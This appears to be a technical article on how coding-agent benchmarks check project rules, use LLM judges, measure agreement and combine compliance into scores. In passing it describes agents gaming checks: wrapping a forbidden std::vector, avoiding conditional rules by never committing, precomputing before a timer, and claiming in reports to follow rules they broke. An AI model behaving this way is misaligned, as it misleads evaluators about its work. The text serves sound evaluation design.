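ProjDevBench's big-integer task requires a file called `code.cpp`. An empty file would pass a check that only looks for that name. A better check also confirms that the file contains the solution, for example by compiling only that file with the functional tests.

Zero2Repo requires the agent to submit its work by writing one exact line to `/logs/agent/submit`. If the file is missing or wrong, the hidden tests never run. In 19 of 306 runs, the agent stopped without submitting, and 18 of these runs came from three of the four lowest-scoring combinations of model and scaffold. The instructions state the requirement clearly, but the agent may have given up on the task in these runs rather than forgotten the rule.

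Other rules forbid leftover build files. Seven ProjDevBench tasks require a repository without the build files of CMake, a tool that prepares C++ projects for compilation. These include the file `CMakeCache.txt` and the folder `CMakeFiles`. Committing `CMakeCache.txt` can break the build on another computer, because the file records the folder where CMake created it and CMake normally won't reuse it in a different folder.

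A check for these leftovers should look at the names of the committed files. Searching the contents of the repository for "CMakeFiles" would reject a project whose `.gitignore` file correctly lists that folder. This command prints only committed build files:

```sh
git ls-files | grep -E '(^|/)(CMakeFiles/|CMakeCache\.txt$)'
```

Two other ProjDevBench tasks require `.gitignore` to list both names. This is a different rule, because `.gitignore` has no effect on files that Git already tracks. An agent that commits its build files and then adds the entries passes the `.gitignore` check, but the build files remain in the repository. An agent that builds the project in a separate folder and never edits `.gitignore` fails the check, even though its repository contains no build files.

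### The executable named `code`

Six ProjDevBench tasks require the CMake configuration to produce an executable named `code`. The obvious static check searches `CMakeLists.txt` for `add_executable(code`. It would reject this valid project:

```cmake
cmake_minimum_required(VERSION 3.16)
project(Bookstore CXX)

add_executable(bookstore main.cpp storage.cpp)
set_target_properties(bookstore PROPERTIES OUTPUT_NAME code)
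```

CMake uses `bookstore` as its internal name for the program, called the target name. The last line sets the file name separately, so the build produces `code`. The text search can also make the opposite mistake:

| Instructions in `CMakeLists.txt` | Text search | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| `add_executable(code main.cpp)` | Pass | `code` |
| Target `bookstore` with the output name `code` | Fail | `code` |
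| Target `code` with the output name `bookstore` | Pass | `bookstore` |
| `project(code)` and `add_executable(${PROJECT_NAME} main.cpp)` | Fail | `code` |
| `add_executable(app main.cpp)` below the comment `# was add_executable(code main.cpp)` | Pass | `app` |

Lu and colleagues report that agents sometimes produced executables with the wrong name. Their description doesn't make clear whether they checked this by searching the text or by running the build. If they searched the text, some of those verdicts could be false positives like those in the second or fourth row.

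To build the project and look for the executable, the checker can run these commands in a new container with the same compiler and libraries as the agent's:

```sh
git clone "$REPOSITORY" /check/source
find /check/source -type f -name code     # should print nothing
cmake -S /check/source -B /check/build
cmake --build /check/build
find /check -type f -name code -perm -u+x
```

The first search is necessary because an agent may have committed an executable that it built earlier. Without it, the last command could find the old file even if the new build produced nothing. The last command also accepts `code` in any folder. If the judge runs the program from one folder, the rule should name that folder and the checker should look only there.

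A clean build also reveals other faults in the configuration. In one submission to the train ticket task, the agent listed the wrong paths for its source files, so CMake stopped with an error. A text search for the right target name could easily have missed this error.

A build can fail even when the agent followed the naming rule. If `main.cpp` contains a syntax error, for example, no executable appears, even though the configuration gives it the right name. The functional tests already penalize the syntax error, and counting it again as a naming violation would be misleading. When the build fails, a checker can instead use CMake's file API, which lists each target's output file after CMake has read the configuration but before anything compiles.

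### Zero2Repo's build contract

Zero2Repo leaves the final build to the agent. Its instructions include a "build contract" that specifies whether the project needs a build step and where the results must remain. The benchmark runs the hidden tests on an offline copy of the project folder, `/app`, without installing or building the project first, although the tests may compile small programs of their own.

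The copy keeps compiled files and packages the agent installed inside `/app`, but loses environment variables and packages installed elsewhere. An agent can therefore build a program that works in its own container but fails the hidden tests.

Zero2Repo may thus require compiled files that ProjDevBench forbids. Both policies are reasonable. Developers usually keep build files out of a source repository, but a finished product has to include whatever the user needs to run it. An agent therefore has to read the instructions for each task instead of relying on a general habit.

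Zero2Repo doesn't separately check for required build outputs. If the agent doesn't build the program, the hidden tests fail and the task scores zero, the same as a task with a small bug. The share of tests passed can help distinguish the two, because a missing program would fail nearly all of them. Each of the 121 submissions that were tested and rejected passed at least 30% of its tests, so probably none of them lacked its main build output.

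Tests that use the agent's own build may run an outdated program, a problem that rebuilding from source avoids. If an agent compiles its program, fixes a bug in the source and forgets to compile again, the submission can fail even though the source is correct. An old executable can also pass when the current source no longer compiles.

A tester can detect both cases by building the source again in another container and running the tests on both executables. Comparing their hashes is less reliable because compilers often include folder names or build times in their output, which can give two builds of the same source different hashes.

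## Judging rules that a simple program cannot check

A program can list a project's headers or compare its files, but it can't easily determine whether a data structure holds a bookshop's "main data" or whether a failing test shows the bug described in the task. Benchmarks usually give such questions to an LLM judge, a language model that receives a rule and some evidence and decides whether the agent followed the rule. Judges make mistakes, so testers need to know how often they wrongly pass an agent and how often they wrongly fail one.

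### Which rules need a judge or the trajectory

| Rule | Evidence | What a program can establish | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not keep the main data permanently in memory | Source code | Which containers exist for the program's whole run | Whether one of them holds the main data |
| Reproduce the bug before editing | Trajectory | Whether a test ran before the first edit | Whether its output shows this bug |
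| Report the commands you ran | Trajectory, including the final message | Which commands ran | Whether the report describes them accurately |

The first rule comes from ProjDevBench's Bookstore task. A program that reads every book into a `std::map` at startup and keeps them there until exit breaks the rule, but one that uses a `std::map` only to record where each book is on disk probably follows it. A text search finds `std::map` in both programs, and a syntax tree doesn't help much, because the programs differ in what they use the map for.

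Lu and colleagues leave four other rules to their judge. One forbids using the file system as a database, which presumably means storing each record as its own file. Two concern the correct use of a GPU simulator. The fourth limits assembly programs to 65,536 lines and forbids out-of-bounds access. A single command can count lines, so splitting this rule in two would leave the judge to check only for out-of-bounds access, which is harder.

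### How OctoBench records and judges trajectories

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 217 coding tasks that uses trajectory evidence. It tests whether agents follow instructions from several places at once, including the user's request, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the request) and files such as `AGENTS.md`. The tasks run in the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid scaffolds.

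In 158 of the tasks, the scaffold also inserts reminders that the user never sees. A tester who had only the request and the final code wouldn't know about these rules. OctoBench therefore sends every call to the model through a proxy, a program that saves each request and response. Each request repeats the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. A second step merges the calls into one conversation, removes duplicates and numbers the agent's turns. It also shortens very long outputs, which could remove a line that the judge needs. The log doesn't show what a script changed on disk, so rules about protected files still need a file comparison.

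The checklists also come from trajectories. An agent based on GPT-5.1 attempted each task 16 times, and GPT-5.1 proposed yes-or-no checks from each attempt. Repeated attempts probably help because some rules apply only in certain situations, such as a rule about commit messages, which matters only if the agent commits something. GPT-5.1 then merged the lists, and people reviewed them with a language model's help, which left 7,098 items, or about 33 per task. Two annotators audited a sample and found that over 95% of the items were clear, rested on explicit evidence and didn't conflict with or duplicate others. Some of the rest combined several requirements or tested a rule that nobody had stated.

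Three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) judge every item, and the benchmark averages their scores. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's quirks but can't remove mistakes that all three share. A model's rank differed by at most one place between judges, but the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 passed every item ranged from 25.9% to 31.3% depending on the judge. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the exact scores. Two of the judges were also among the models tested, and neither ranked itself higher than the other judges did.

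### How ANCHOR divides the work

OctoBench gives every item to LLM judges. In ANCHOR, Zhu and colleagues check items with programs where they can. A language model turns each constraint into a checklist item with a question, a condition for passing and one type of evidence (the diff, the trajectory or the commit messages). It then picks one or more of eight rule templates, or the LLM judge if the rule depends on meaning. If it picks several methods, the item passes only if all of them pass.

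The last column below gives gaps that follow from the way the prompt describes the templates.

| Template | What it checks | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| `path_filter` | Changed files are on permitted paths, or not on forbidden ones | Misses a file that the agent edited and then restored |
| `file_count` | Number of changed files | Counts a generated file like any other |
| `line_count` | Lines added or deleted, or the difference | Rewriting 200 lines in place gives a difference of zero |
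| `command_presence` | A command appears in the trajectory, or doesn't | Accepts `pip install pytest` as a use of `pytest` |
| `command_arg_check` | A command has a required or forbidden option | A ban on `--no-verify` misses its short form, `git commit -n` |
| `action_sequence` | Actions occur in a given order | Ignores anything before the first match |
| `import_check` | Added lines import a named module, or don't | Can't check for "any new dependency" |
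| `regex_match` | Text matches a pattern, or doesn't | Treats an edited line as entirely new |

The gap in `action_sequence` affects the rule about reproducing the bug. An item might check for `pytest`, then `edit`, then `pytest`. An agent that edits, tests, edits again and tests again would pass, because its last three steps match that sequence. A check that rejects any edit before the first test would catch this.

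Order checks can also be too strict. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule that required a fixed sequence of steps caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and raised no false alarms on clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the paper's main set of rules accepted, probably because agents can complete a task properly in more than one order.

ANCHOR gives its LLM judge an item's question, its passing condition and an excerpt of the evidence. The judge returns a pass or fail with a brief reason. ANCHOR instructs the judge to pass a conditional rule if the condition never arises. For example, if a rule sets the format of commit messages and the agent never commits, ANCHOR gives the agent credit for the rule, while OctoBench leaves it out of the score.

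### How closely judges agree with people

Researchers usually validate a judge by having people decide the same cases and counting how often the verdicts match. This raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. In *AgentLTL* (2026), an automatic check and an LLM judge both assessed whether tool results supported an agent's answer, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. The check found support in only 20.9% of runs and the judge in 6.4%. Two evaluators who answered yes at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, mostly because both would answer no.

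Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far the agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

```text
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Here, kappa is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Three coding benchmarks did much better:

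| Benchmark | What people and the judge both decided | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProjDevBench | Whether submissions broke explicit rules | 85.2% | 0.710 |
| ANCHOR | 480 checklist items | 89.4% | 0.78 |
| OctoBench | About 200 checklist items | 81.5% | 0.63 |

The samples and questions differ, so these figures don't show that ANCHOR has the best judge. Five engineers labelled its 480 items, and Zhu and colleagues compared the judge's labels with the majority's. Kappa was 0.86 on items that a program could check, 0.79 on straightforward questions of meaning, and 0.69 on the hardest items, which concern order and priority. The items that a program could check raise the overall figure, although programs should normally decide them. The engineers saw the same excerpts as the judge, so the study couldn't detect errors caused by an excerpt that left out something important.

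Most of the disagreements followed three patterns:

- **Partial evidence (41.2%).** The judge passed an item when the agent had met only part of the condition. For example, a report was supposed to list changed files, commands and test results, but left one out.
- **Wrong order (26.7%).** The judge accepted a run in which the agent took both required steps in the wrong order, such as reproducing the bug only after a first edit.
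- **Words without action (19.4%).** The agent acknowledged a rule in its final report but didn't follow it.

In all three patterns the judge was more lenient than the engineers, so it probably misses real violations more often than it reports false ones. Its prompt may contribute to this, because it instructs the judge to pass an item if the evidence "reasonably demonstrates" the condition, and not to dismiss the agent's own report outright. Splitting the reporting rule into three items, one each for files, commands and results, would prevent many errors in the first pattern.

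A judge's reliability also depends on the question. Do and colleagues had three annotators label 200 runs from SWE-MISBEHAVIOR. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotators 96.5% of the time on whether the agent had read the right files, but only 72.0% on whether it had met the task's requirements. The researchers attribute the lower figure to long logs, because the judge has to follow every action and work out the combined result. The choice of model mattered too. On whether an agent had used excessive resources, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people in 98% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 48%.

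Human judgments are also imperfect. *AgentLens* (2026) describes grading long coding trajectories by hand as exhausting and error-prone. OctoBench's two human experts agreed with each other on 91% of items.

### How often an accusation is right

Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions break a rule, and a judge errs 14.8% of the time, the disagreement rate in ProjDevBench's study. If that rate is the same for violations and compliant submissions, the judge will flag about 85 of the 100 violations and 133 of the 900 compliant submissions, so only 39% of its 218 flags will be right. If half of the submissions broke the rule, 85% of its flags would be right. A judge that looks good on a balanced validation sample can therefore do badly when violations are rare.

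The equal error rates are an assumption, and the figures from Lu and colleagues suggest that it is wrong. With equal error rates, an accuracy of 0.852 can give a kappa of at most 0.704. The reported kappa of 0.710 is possible only if nearly all the errors went in one direction, assuming that both figures come from the same yes-or-no verdicts. For example, the figures fit a sample of 27 verdicts in which people found 12 violations and the judge found those 12 plus four more. They fit equally well if people found 16 violations and the judge missed four of them. Nothing in the two figures shows which way the errors went, and the difference is large:

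| Judge's errors | Violations caught, out of 100 | False accusations, out of 900 | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8% in both directions | 85 | 133 | 39% |
| Only false accusations (4 of every 15 compliant submissions) | 100 | 240 | 29% |
| Only missed violations (4 of every 16 violations) | 75 | 0 | 100% |

A study can avoid this uncertainty by reporting the two error rates separately. It can also reduce it by sampling equal numbers of passes and fails from the judge, as Ding and colleagues did. About 100 of their 200 verdicts were therefore fails, and the human experts disagreed with about 37 of the 200. Even if all 37 were fails, about 63% of the judge's fails would still be correct.

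Judges have flagged many violations that people did not find, and they have also missed most of the problems present. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a judge to check four policies for a flight-booking agent. It flagged 77% of the cases, while people found violations in 20%, and only 24% of its flags were correct. Its verdicts agreed more than 90% of the time when the researchers repeated the question, so a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge found only about a fifth of the defect patterns in agents that handle transactions. A low violation rate from such a judge is weak evidence that agents rarely break the rules.

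A tester who knows both error rates can correct the overall violation rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges:

```text
true rate = (reported rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)
```

Sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of compliant submissions that it passes. In the example with equal error rates, the judge reports violations in 21.8% of submissions. The formula gives (0.218 + 0.852 − 1) / (0.852 + 0.852 − 1), or about 10%, which is the true rate. The formula doesn't identify which agents were wrongly flagged, so it can't correct the verdict on any single submission.

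### Programs first, then a judge

Mishra and colleagues rescored their results using only programs. One of their policies required the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing a booking. In the human study, every violation the judge flagged under this policy was a false alarm. A program can check the policy instead by looking for a confirmation before the tool call.

*OpenComputer* (2026) also supports using programs to judge agents, in this case agents that operate ordinary software. Programs matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge matched them on 95. Part of the difference arose because the programs could inspect the software's final state, while the judge worked from the action log and screenshots.

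For a rule that needs judgement, a program can still do the first part of the work. The check for "reproduce the bug before editing" could run like this:

1. A program finds the agent's first edit to the source code. If the agent ran no code before it, the agent broke the rule and the judge isn't needed.
2. Otherwise, the program extracts the earlier commands and their full output.
3. The judge receives only this extract and one narrow question: "Does this output show the error described in the task?"
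4. A person reads the cases that the judge fails, along with a sample of those it passes.

Similarly, for the Bookstore rule, a program could pass submissions that have no long-lived containers and send the others to the judge with the relevant code. It would have to treat plain arrays and the agent's own container classes as containers, or it would miss some violations.

This filtering also makes the judge's flags more reliable. Suppose programs correctly pass 700 of the 900 compliant submissions in the earlier example and don't pass any violations. The judge then handles 300 submissions, of which 100 break the rule. With the same 14.8% error rate in both directions, it still catches 85 violations but wrongly flags only about 30 compliant submissions, so 74% of its flags are correct. A person then has about 115 flagged submissions to review instead of 218.

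## Turning checks into a score

After running the tests and checking the rules, a benchmark can add the results into one score, fail any submission that breaks a rule, or report test and rule results separately. This choice can reverse the ranking of two agents even if their submissions stay the same.

### ProjDevBench's weighted sum

Lu and colleagues give each submission two scores from 0 to 100, one for the functional tests and one for the code review, and combine them like this:

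```text
final score = 0.8 × test score + 0.2 × review score
```

The test score is the share of test points the program earns. A submission that passes every test but gets zero in the review scores 80. One that earns 74% of the test points and gets a perfect review scores slightly less, at 0.8 × 74 + 20 = 79.2. At these weights, breaking every rule lowers the score as much as losing a quarter of the test points.

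Breaking a single rule loses fewer points. Every rule contributes to the review score, but the paper doesn't give the weights and refers readers to a rule file for each task in the repository. If the three rules for STLite Vector count equally and readability gets full marks, the wrapper around `std::vector` loses 6.7 points for its forbidden header and scores 93.3. A vector that follows every rule but fails a tenth of the tests scores 92.0. Equal weights would also make the penalty for a violation depend on how many rules the task has. Breaking one rule would lose 10 points in the "A+B Problem" task, which has two rules, and 4 points in Bookstore, which has five.

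The review score also includes the readability rating that every task has, so it isn't the percentage of rules an agent kept. With equal weights, readability would make up about 38% of the average review score. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest review score of the 16 combinations tested, 89.31. At that share, it could have reached this score by keeping every rule and averaging 72 for readability, or by getting perfect readability ratings and losing about 17% of the points for the rules.

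The review has little effect on the ranking. The Lu and colleagues leaderboard orders agents by the final score, and these are four of its entries:

| Agent and model | Tests | Review | Final score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 76.73 | 82.31 | 77.85 | 1 |
| Augment, GPT-5 | 72.13 | 73.26 | 72.35 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 63.76 | 89.31 | 68.87 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 64.81 | 83.80 | 68.61 | 8 |

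Ranking by tests alone would swap the last two of these and leave the rest of the top nine in the same order. Someone who wants an agent that follows rules would learn more from the review column than from the rankings.

A weighted sum also gives programs that don't work credit for obeying rules, because a program that does little of what was asked can still obey most bans. On the five tasks without a starting codebase, Gemini CLI had the highest review score of any combination, 94.20, but a test score of only 35.53. The review supplied 18.8 of its 47.3 final points.

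The benchmark keeps only the best final score for each agent and task. If an agent first submits a compliant program that scores 79.2 points, and then one that passes every test but breaks every rule and scores 80, the benchmark keeps the 80.

There is still a good case for a weighted sum when breaking a rule is only a nuisance to the user. If an agent builds a working train ticket system in thousands of lines of code but leaves `CMakeCache.txt` in the repository, a score of zero would be absurd. Lu and colleagues wanted correctness to matter most and violations to lower the score, and the formula does that. It doesn't suit a rule that is the main purpose of the exercise, like the header rule for STLite Vector.

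### Failing a task for any violation

In GPUPhysBench, any violation fails the task, however correct or fast the program is. Sun and colleagues have a strong reason for this rule because they score running time. If an agent does part of the computation before the clock starts, the measured time covers only the rest of the work, and no fixed deduction would correct it.

The paper reports the share of correct programs separately from the share that are correct and also pass the audit. GLM-5.3 reached 88% on the first and 86% on the second, so on one of the 50 tasks its program was correct but violated a constraint. If the paper had reported only the 86%, that violation would look like another numerical error.

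A submission also fails if any of the four audit checks returns no verdict. This keeps unaudited results off the leaderboard, but in a study of instruction-following, the same rule would count a crashed checker as disobedience. Such a study should report missing verdicts separately.

Dente and colleagues count a run as a success only if the server passes all 291 assertions in the test suite and every verifier that applies. They found this measure too noisy to be their main one, because a single failed assertion turns a nearly perfect server into a failure. Their main measure is the average share of assertions passed, where a run that breaks a rule scores zero. Without that penalty, the average drop from the least to the most constrained tasks would have been 28 points instead of 30.

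The two measures can disagree about which agent is better. On the most constrained tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands passed 78.6% of assertions but succeeded in only 8.3% of runs. Kimi-K2.5 in Mini-SWE-Agent passed 53.7% of assertions and succeeded in 33.3% of runs. Each percentage comes from 12 runs, so the success rates represent one run and four runs, a difference that could easily be chance.

Failing every violation works best when a task has a few rules, all of them essential, and reliable programs check them. Otherwise it treats very different submissions alike. The table shows three possible submissions to STLite Vector, again with equal weights and full marks for readability:

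| Submission | Weighted sum | Any violation sets the test score to zero | Separate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around `std::vector` that passes every test | 93.3 | 0 | Tests 100%, header rule broken |
| Own vector that passes every test, with a typo corrected in `exceptions.hpp` | 93.3 | 0 | Tests 100%, helper-file rule broken |
| Own vector that earns 90% of the test points and keeps both rules | 92.0 | 90 | Tests 90%, both rules kept |

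The wrapper and the corrected typo get equally bad results under both combined scores, although only the wrapper is a way of avoiding the work. The separate results distinguish them only because they list which rule was broken; a count such as "one of two rules kept" would be the same for both.

### Item rates and all-items rates

With hundreds of rules, nobody can read every verdict, so even separate reporting needs summary figures. The item rate is the share of individual rules kept, and the all-items rate is the share of tasks in which the agent kept every rule. If a task has *k* checklist items and the agent passes *p* of them, then for *N* tasks:

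```text
pooled item rate   = (p1 + p2 + ... + pN) / (k1 + k2 + ... + kN)
averaged item rate = (p1/k1 + p2/k2 + ... + pN/kN) / N
all-items rate     = (number of tasks where p = k) / N
```

The first two formulas can give different results. Suppose an agent passes 5 of 10 items in one task and 38 of 40 in another. Its pooled rate is 43 out of 50, or 86%. Its averaged rate is the mean of 50% and 95%, or 72.5%, because the short checklist counts as much as the long one.

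Zhu and colleagues score ANCHOR by pooling its items, and Ding and colleagues score OctoBench by averaging over its tasks. ANCHOR has 2,836 items for single rules and 600 for the AND, THEN and PRIORITY relations between rules. The table gives the best agent's result on each benchmark: Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline for ANCHOR and Claude Opus 4.5 for OctoBench.

| Benchmark | Metric | Definition | Best agent |
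|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | ACR | Single-rule items passed, pooled | 70.1% |
| ANCHOR | CCR | Relation items passed, pooled | 63.7% |
| ANCHOR | IPR | Items of both kinds passed, pooled | 69.0% |
| ANCHOR | FCCR | Tasks with every item passed | 19.0% |
| OctoBench | CSR | Share of items passed in each task, averaged over tasks | 85.6% |
| OctoBench | ISR | Tasks with every item passed | 28.1% |

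IPR is a weighted average of ACR and CCR. For Opus 4.8 it is (2,836 × 70.1 + 600 × 63.7) / 3,436, or 69.0%. IPR counts some mistakes twice, because an agent that breaks one of two rules joined with AND fails both the item for that rule and the item for the relation. ACR is therefore the closest of the four to a plain item rate.

ANCHOR counts items that never apply as passed, which gives a higher item rate than leaving them out, as OctoBench does. Suppose a task has 10 items, two of which never apply, and the agent passes six of the other eight. ANCHOR's method gives 80% (8 of 10) and OctoBench's gives 75% (6 of 8). The all-items rate is the same under both methods, because neither counts an item that never applies as a failure.

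Leaving out items that don't apply lets an agent avoid rules by never triggering them. For example, an agent that never commits its work avoids every rule about commit messages. Ding and colleagues call for more protection against this. Publishing how many items applied to each agent would at least make it visible.

### Why agents pass most items but few whole tasks

Opus 4.5 passed 85.6% of OctoBench's items and passed every item in 28.1% of tasks. With long checklists, the second figure will inevitably be lower than the first, but 28.1% is surprisingly high and needs explaining.

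OctoBench has about 33 items per task. If an agent passed each item independently with probability 0.856, it would pass all 33 about 0.6% of the time (0.856³³). The actual rate is more than 40 times as high. Some of the 33 items may not have applied, but even with 20 applicable items, the expected rate under independence would be only about 4.5%.

Failures must therefore cluster in certain tasks. Differences in difficulty among the items within each task aren't enough, because they make a perfect result less likely. If each task has two independent items and an agent passes each item 75% of the time, it gets a perfect result in 56% of tasks. If it always passes one and passes the other half the time, it still passes 75% of items, but gets a perfect result in only 50% of tasks.

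Failures may be concentrated in some tasks because those tasks are harder, or because one mistake causes several failures. For example, an agent that never opens an instruction file may break many of the rules in it. Opus 4.5 had no failures in 28% of tasks and failed about a fifth of the items in the rest, which is six or seven on a checklist of 33. For someone who has to check the agent's work, this is better than the average of four or five failures in every task, because more than a quarter of the tasks need no correction. Testers also have reason to look for a common cause in the tasks with the most failures.

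Failures also cluster in ANCHOR. If items failed independently, Opus 4.8 would pass every item in about 3% of tasks, with 9.6 items per task, but it did so in 19.0%. The clustering comes partly from the benchmark's design, because relation items depend on the single-rule items they connect.

Clustering can also make the item rate a poor guide to the all-items rate. In Cline, GPT-5.4-Mini passed 30.8% of ANCHOR's items and Kimi-K2.5 passed 59.1%, but the two models passed every item in almost the same share of tasks, 4.1% and 3.9%. Perhaps GPT-5.4-Mini broke down completely in many runs and worked normally in the others.

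### Longer checklists and easier items

Adding rules to a task can lower the all-items rate but never raise it. If an agent keeps each rule independently with 95% probability, however many rules the task has, it keeps all of them in 86% of tasks with three rules, 60% with 10 and 18% with 33.

This affects how to read one of ANCHOR's results. Zhu and colleagues sorted tasks by the number of grouped rules plus the number of links between them. As this total rose from 8–16 to 29–46, the all-items rate fell from 11.2% to 4.2% in OpenCode and from 9.4% to 2.7% in Cline. This could mean that agents have trouble coordinating many rules, but the longer checklists would have lowered the rate anyway. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two effects would require comparing tasks with the same number of items.

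One way to compare checklists of different lengths is to ask how likely the agent is to have kept all of, say, five items drawn at random from each task. If it passed 30 of 33 items, the answer is 60%:

```text
(30/33) × (29/32) × (28/31) × (27/30) × (26/29) = 0.60
```

Averaged over all tasks, this figure still penalizes an agent for breaking several rules in the same task, but it doesn't fall just because the checklist is longer. Comparing checklists of different lengths this way is fair only if their items are similarly difficult.

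Item rates have the opposite weakness, because easy items raise them. If ANCHOR added 10 rules per task that every agent keeps, Opus 4.8's item rate would rise from 69% to about 85%, close to OctoBench's best result, but its all-items rate would stay at 19.0%. We therefore can't tell from the difference between 69.0% and 85.6% whether Opus 4.8 follows instructions worse than Opus 4.5, because the two models had different rules to follow.

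### Severity

Under FCCR, an agent fails the whole task whether it omits one command from its final report or breaks a public interface. Under the item rate, either mistake counts as one failed item, plus any relation items that also fail.

Zhu and colleagues suggest giving each item a weight and dividing the weight of the items passed by the total weight. Whoever runs the benchmark has to set the weights before seeing any results, or they could choose weights that favour a particular agent. But an agent can still make up for a serious violation by following minor rules. Suppose a task has one essential rule with a weight of 5 and ten minor rules with a weight of 1 each. An agent that breaks only the essential rule scores 10/15, or 67%. One that breaks six minor rules scores lower, at 9/15, or 60%, although its work may be usable.

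A simpler solution is to label the essential rules in advance and report the share of tasks in which the agent followed all of them. For STLite Vector, the header rule would be essential. A rule against changing `exceptions.hpp` could be essential or minor, depending on whether the user will overwrite the file anyway.

Pooling also gives larger categories more weight, even if nobody chose the weights. The three largest categories in ANCHOR contain 55% of its single rules, while the category for dependencies and builds contains only 49 of 2,836. An agent that broke all 49 would lose at most 1.7 points of ACR. Averaging the ten category rates would raise that category's weight to a tenth of the total, but that tenth would depend on only 49 rules. Anyone interested in dependencies should look at that category's rate directly and treat small differences as noise.

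### Rules that another rule overrides

A PRIORITY relation in ANCHOR might put preserving the public interface above a 50-line limit on the change. Suppose preserving the interface takes 60 lines and the agent does exactly that:

| Checklist item | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Preserve the public interface | Pass |
| Change at most 50 lines | Fail |
| Give priority to the interface | Pass |

The agent did what the user asked but passes only two of the three items, so FCCR counts the task as a failure. A low FCCR can therefore partly reflect tasks in which the agent made the right choice.

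A score should excuse an agent for breaking a less important rule only when that rule conflicts with a more important one. If it ignored the lesser rule whenever the agent kept the more important one, an agent could write 60 lines without penalty when 45 would have preserved the interface. Someone therefore has to check, for each task, whether the rules really conflict, ideally by trying to write a solution that satisfies both. Zhu and colleagues say that a fairer score would need labels showing when one rule overrides another. Until those labels exist, benchmark developers can publish the literal rate next to one that excuses overridden rules, and the correct figure will lie between them.

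Ding and colleagues checked that the instructions in each of OctoBench's 217 main tasks were consistent, and put deliberate conflicts in a separate set of 32 tasks. For that set, they report which instruction the agent followed and count neither choice as a violation.

### Which figures to publish

An agent's test score and all-items rate don't determine how often it solves the task and follows every rule in the same run. Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of ANCHOR's tasks and passed every item in 19.0%, so in at least 24.6% of runs it solved the task but failed an item. The share of runs in which it solved the task and passed every item could be anywhere from zero to 19.0%.

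For all the other agents, Zhu and colleagues also report the all-items rate separately for completed and uncompleted tasks, which makes it possible to work out the missing figure. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode had these results in its 358 tasks:

| | Passed every item | Failed at least one item |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 18 | 112 |
| Did not complete it | 23 | 205 |

The agent produced working code that followed all the rules in 18 tasks, or 5.0%. Its all-items rate is 11.5%, but more than half of the runs that passed every item didn't solve the task. Some of those runs may have passed because they did too little to break a prohibition or trigger a conditional rule.

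This table of four counts is the most useful summary a benchmark can publish, and it takes almost no space. For project constraints, the following figures should go with it:

- the test score, without any deduction for broken rules;
- for each rule or type of rule, how often it applied, how often the agent kept or broke it, and how often the check gave no verdict;
- the item rate, with a note on whether it is pooled or averaged over tasks;
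- the all-items rate, with the number of items per task and a separate figure for the essential rules;
- readability and other matters of degree, outside the compliance figures.

Each rate also needs a margin of error calculated by task. Failures cluster within tasks, so 3,436 items provide much less evidence than the same number of independent items would. For Opus 4.8's all-items rate of 19.0%, 358 tasks give a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 23%. This interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation in the agent's behaviour between repeated runs of the same task.

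Some benchmarks need a single number for a leaderboard. A reasonable choice is the test score, set to zero if the agent breaks an essential rule and reduced by a small published amount for each minor violation. For STLite Vector, the wrapper would score zero, and a vector that follows the rules and passes 90% of the tests would score 90. If the helper-file rule is minor, correcting the typo would lower the score by a few points.

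## Comparing runs with and without the rule

An agent can get a high compliance score without following any rules. For example, an agent that never adds packages complies with a ban on new packages even if it hasn't read the ban. To find out whether a rule changed the agent's behavior, testers also need control runs, in which the agent does the same tasks without the rule. They then compare the results of the same compliance check on both sets of runs.

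### How much a rule changes

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks with the rule "Do not add new packages" and complies in 95 of them. In control runs of the same tasks, it complies in 93. Its score is 95%, but only about two points of that come from the rule. It also helps to work out what share of the violations the rule prevented:

```text
share prevented = (rate with rule - rate without rule) / (100% - rate without rule)
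```

| Invented rule | Complies without the rule | Complies with the rule | Violations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not add new packages | 93% | 95% | 29% |
| List every command you ran in the final report | 20% | 80% | 75% |

The agent keeps the reporting rule less often but responds to it far more.

The two-point difference could also be chance. With 100 runs in each condition, its 95% interval is roughly −5 to +9 points. A tester would need about 2,200 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 93% to 95%. It takes far fewer runs to detect a large effect, such as the rise from 4.2% to 91.4% that Xu and Wu got by telling agents to follow the existing code.

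Errors in the compliance check matter more in this comparison than in a plain score. If the check wrongly fails 5% of compliant runs in both conditions, the 29% in the table falls to 16%.

For STLite Vector, the control version of the task would leave out the list of permitted headers and change nothing else. Agents following the header rule when it is present would be strong evidence of obedience if most of them wrapped `std::vector` in the control, but weak evidence if they still wrote their own vector because the task asks for one.

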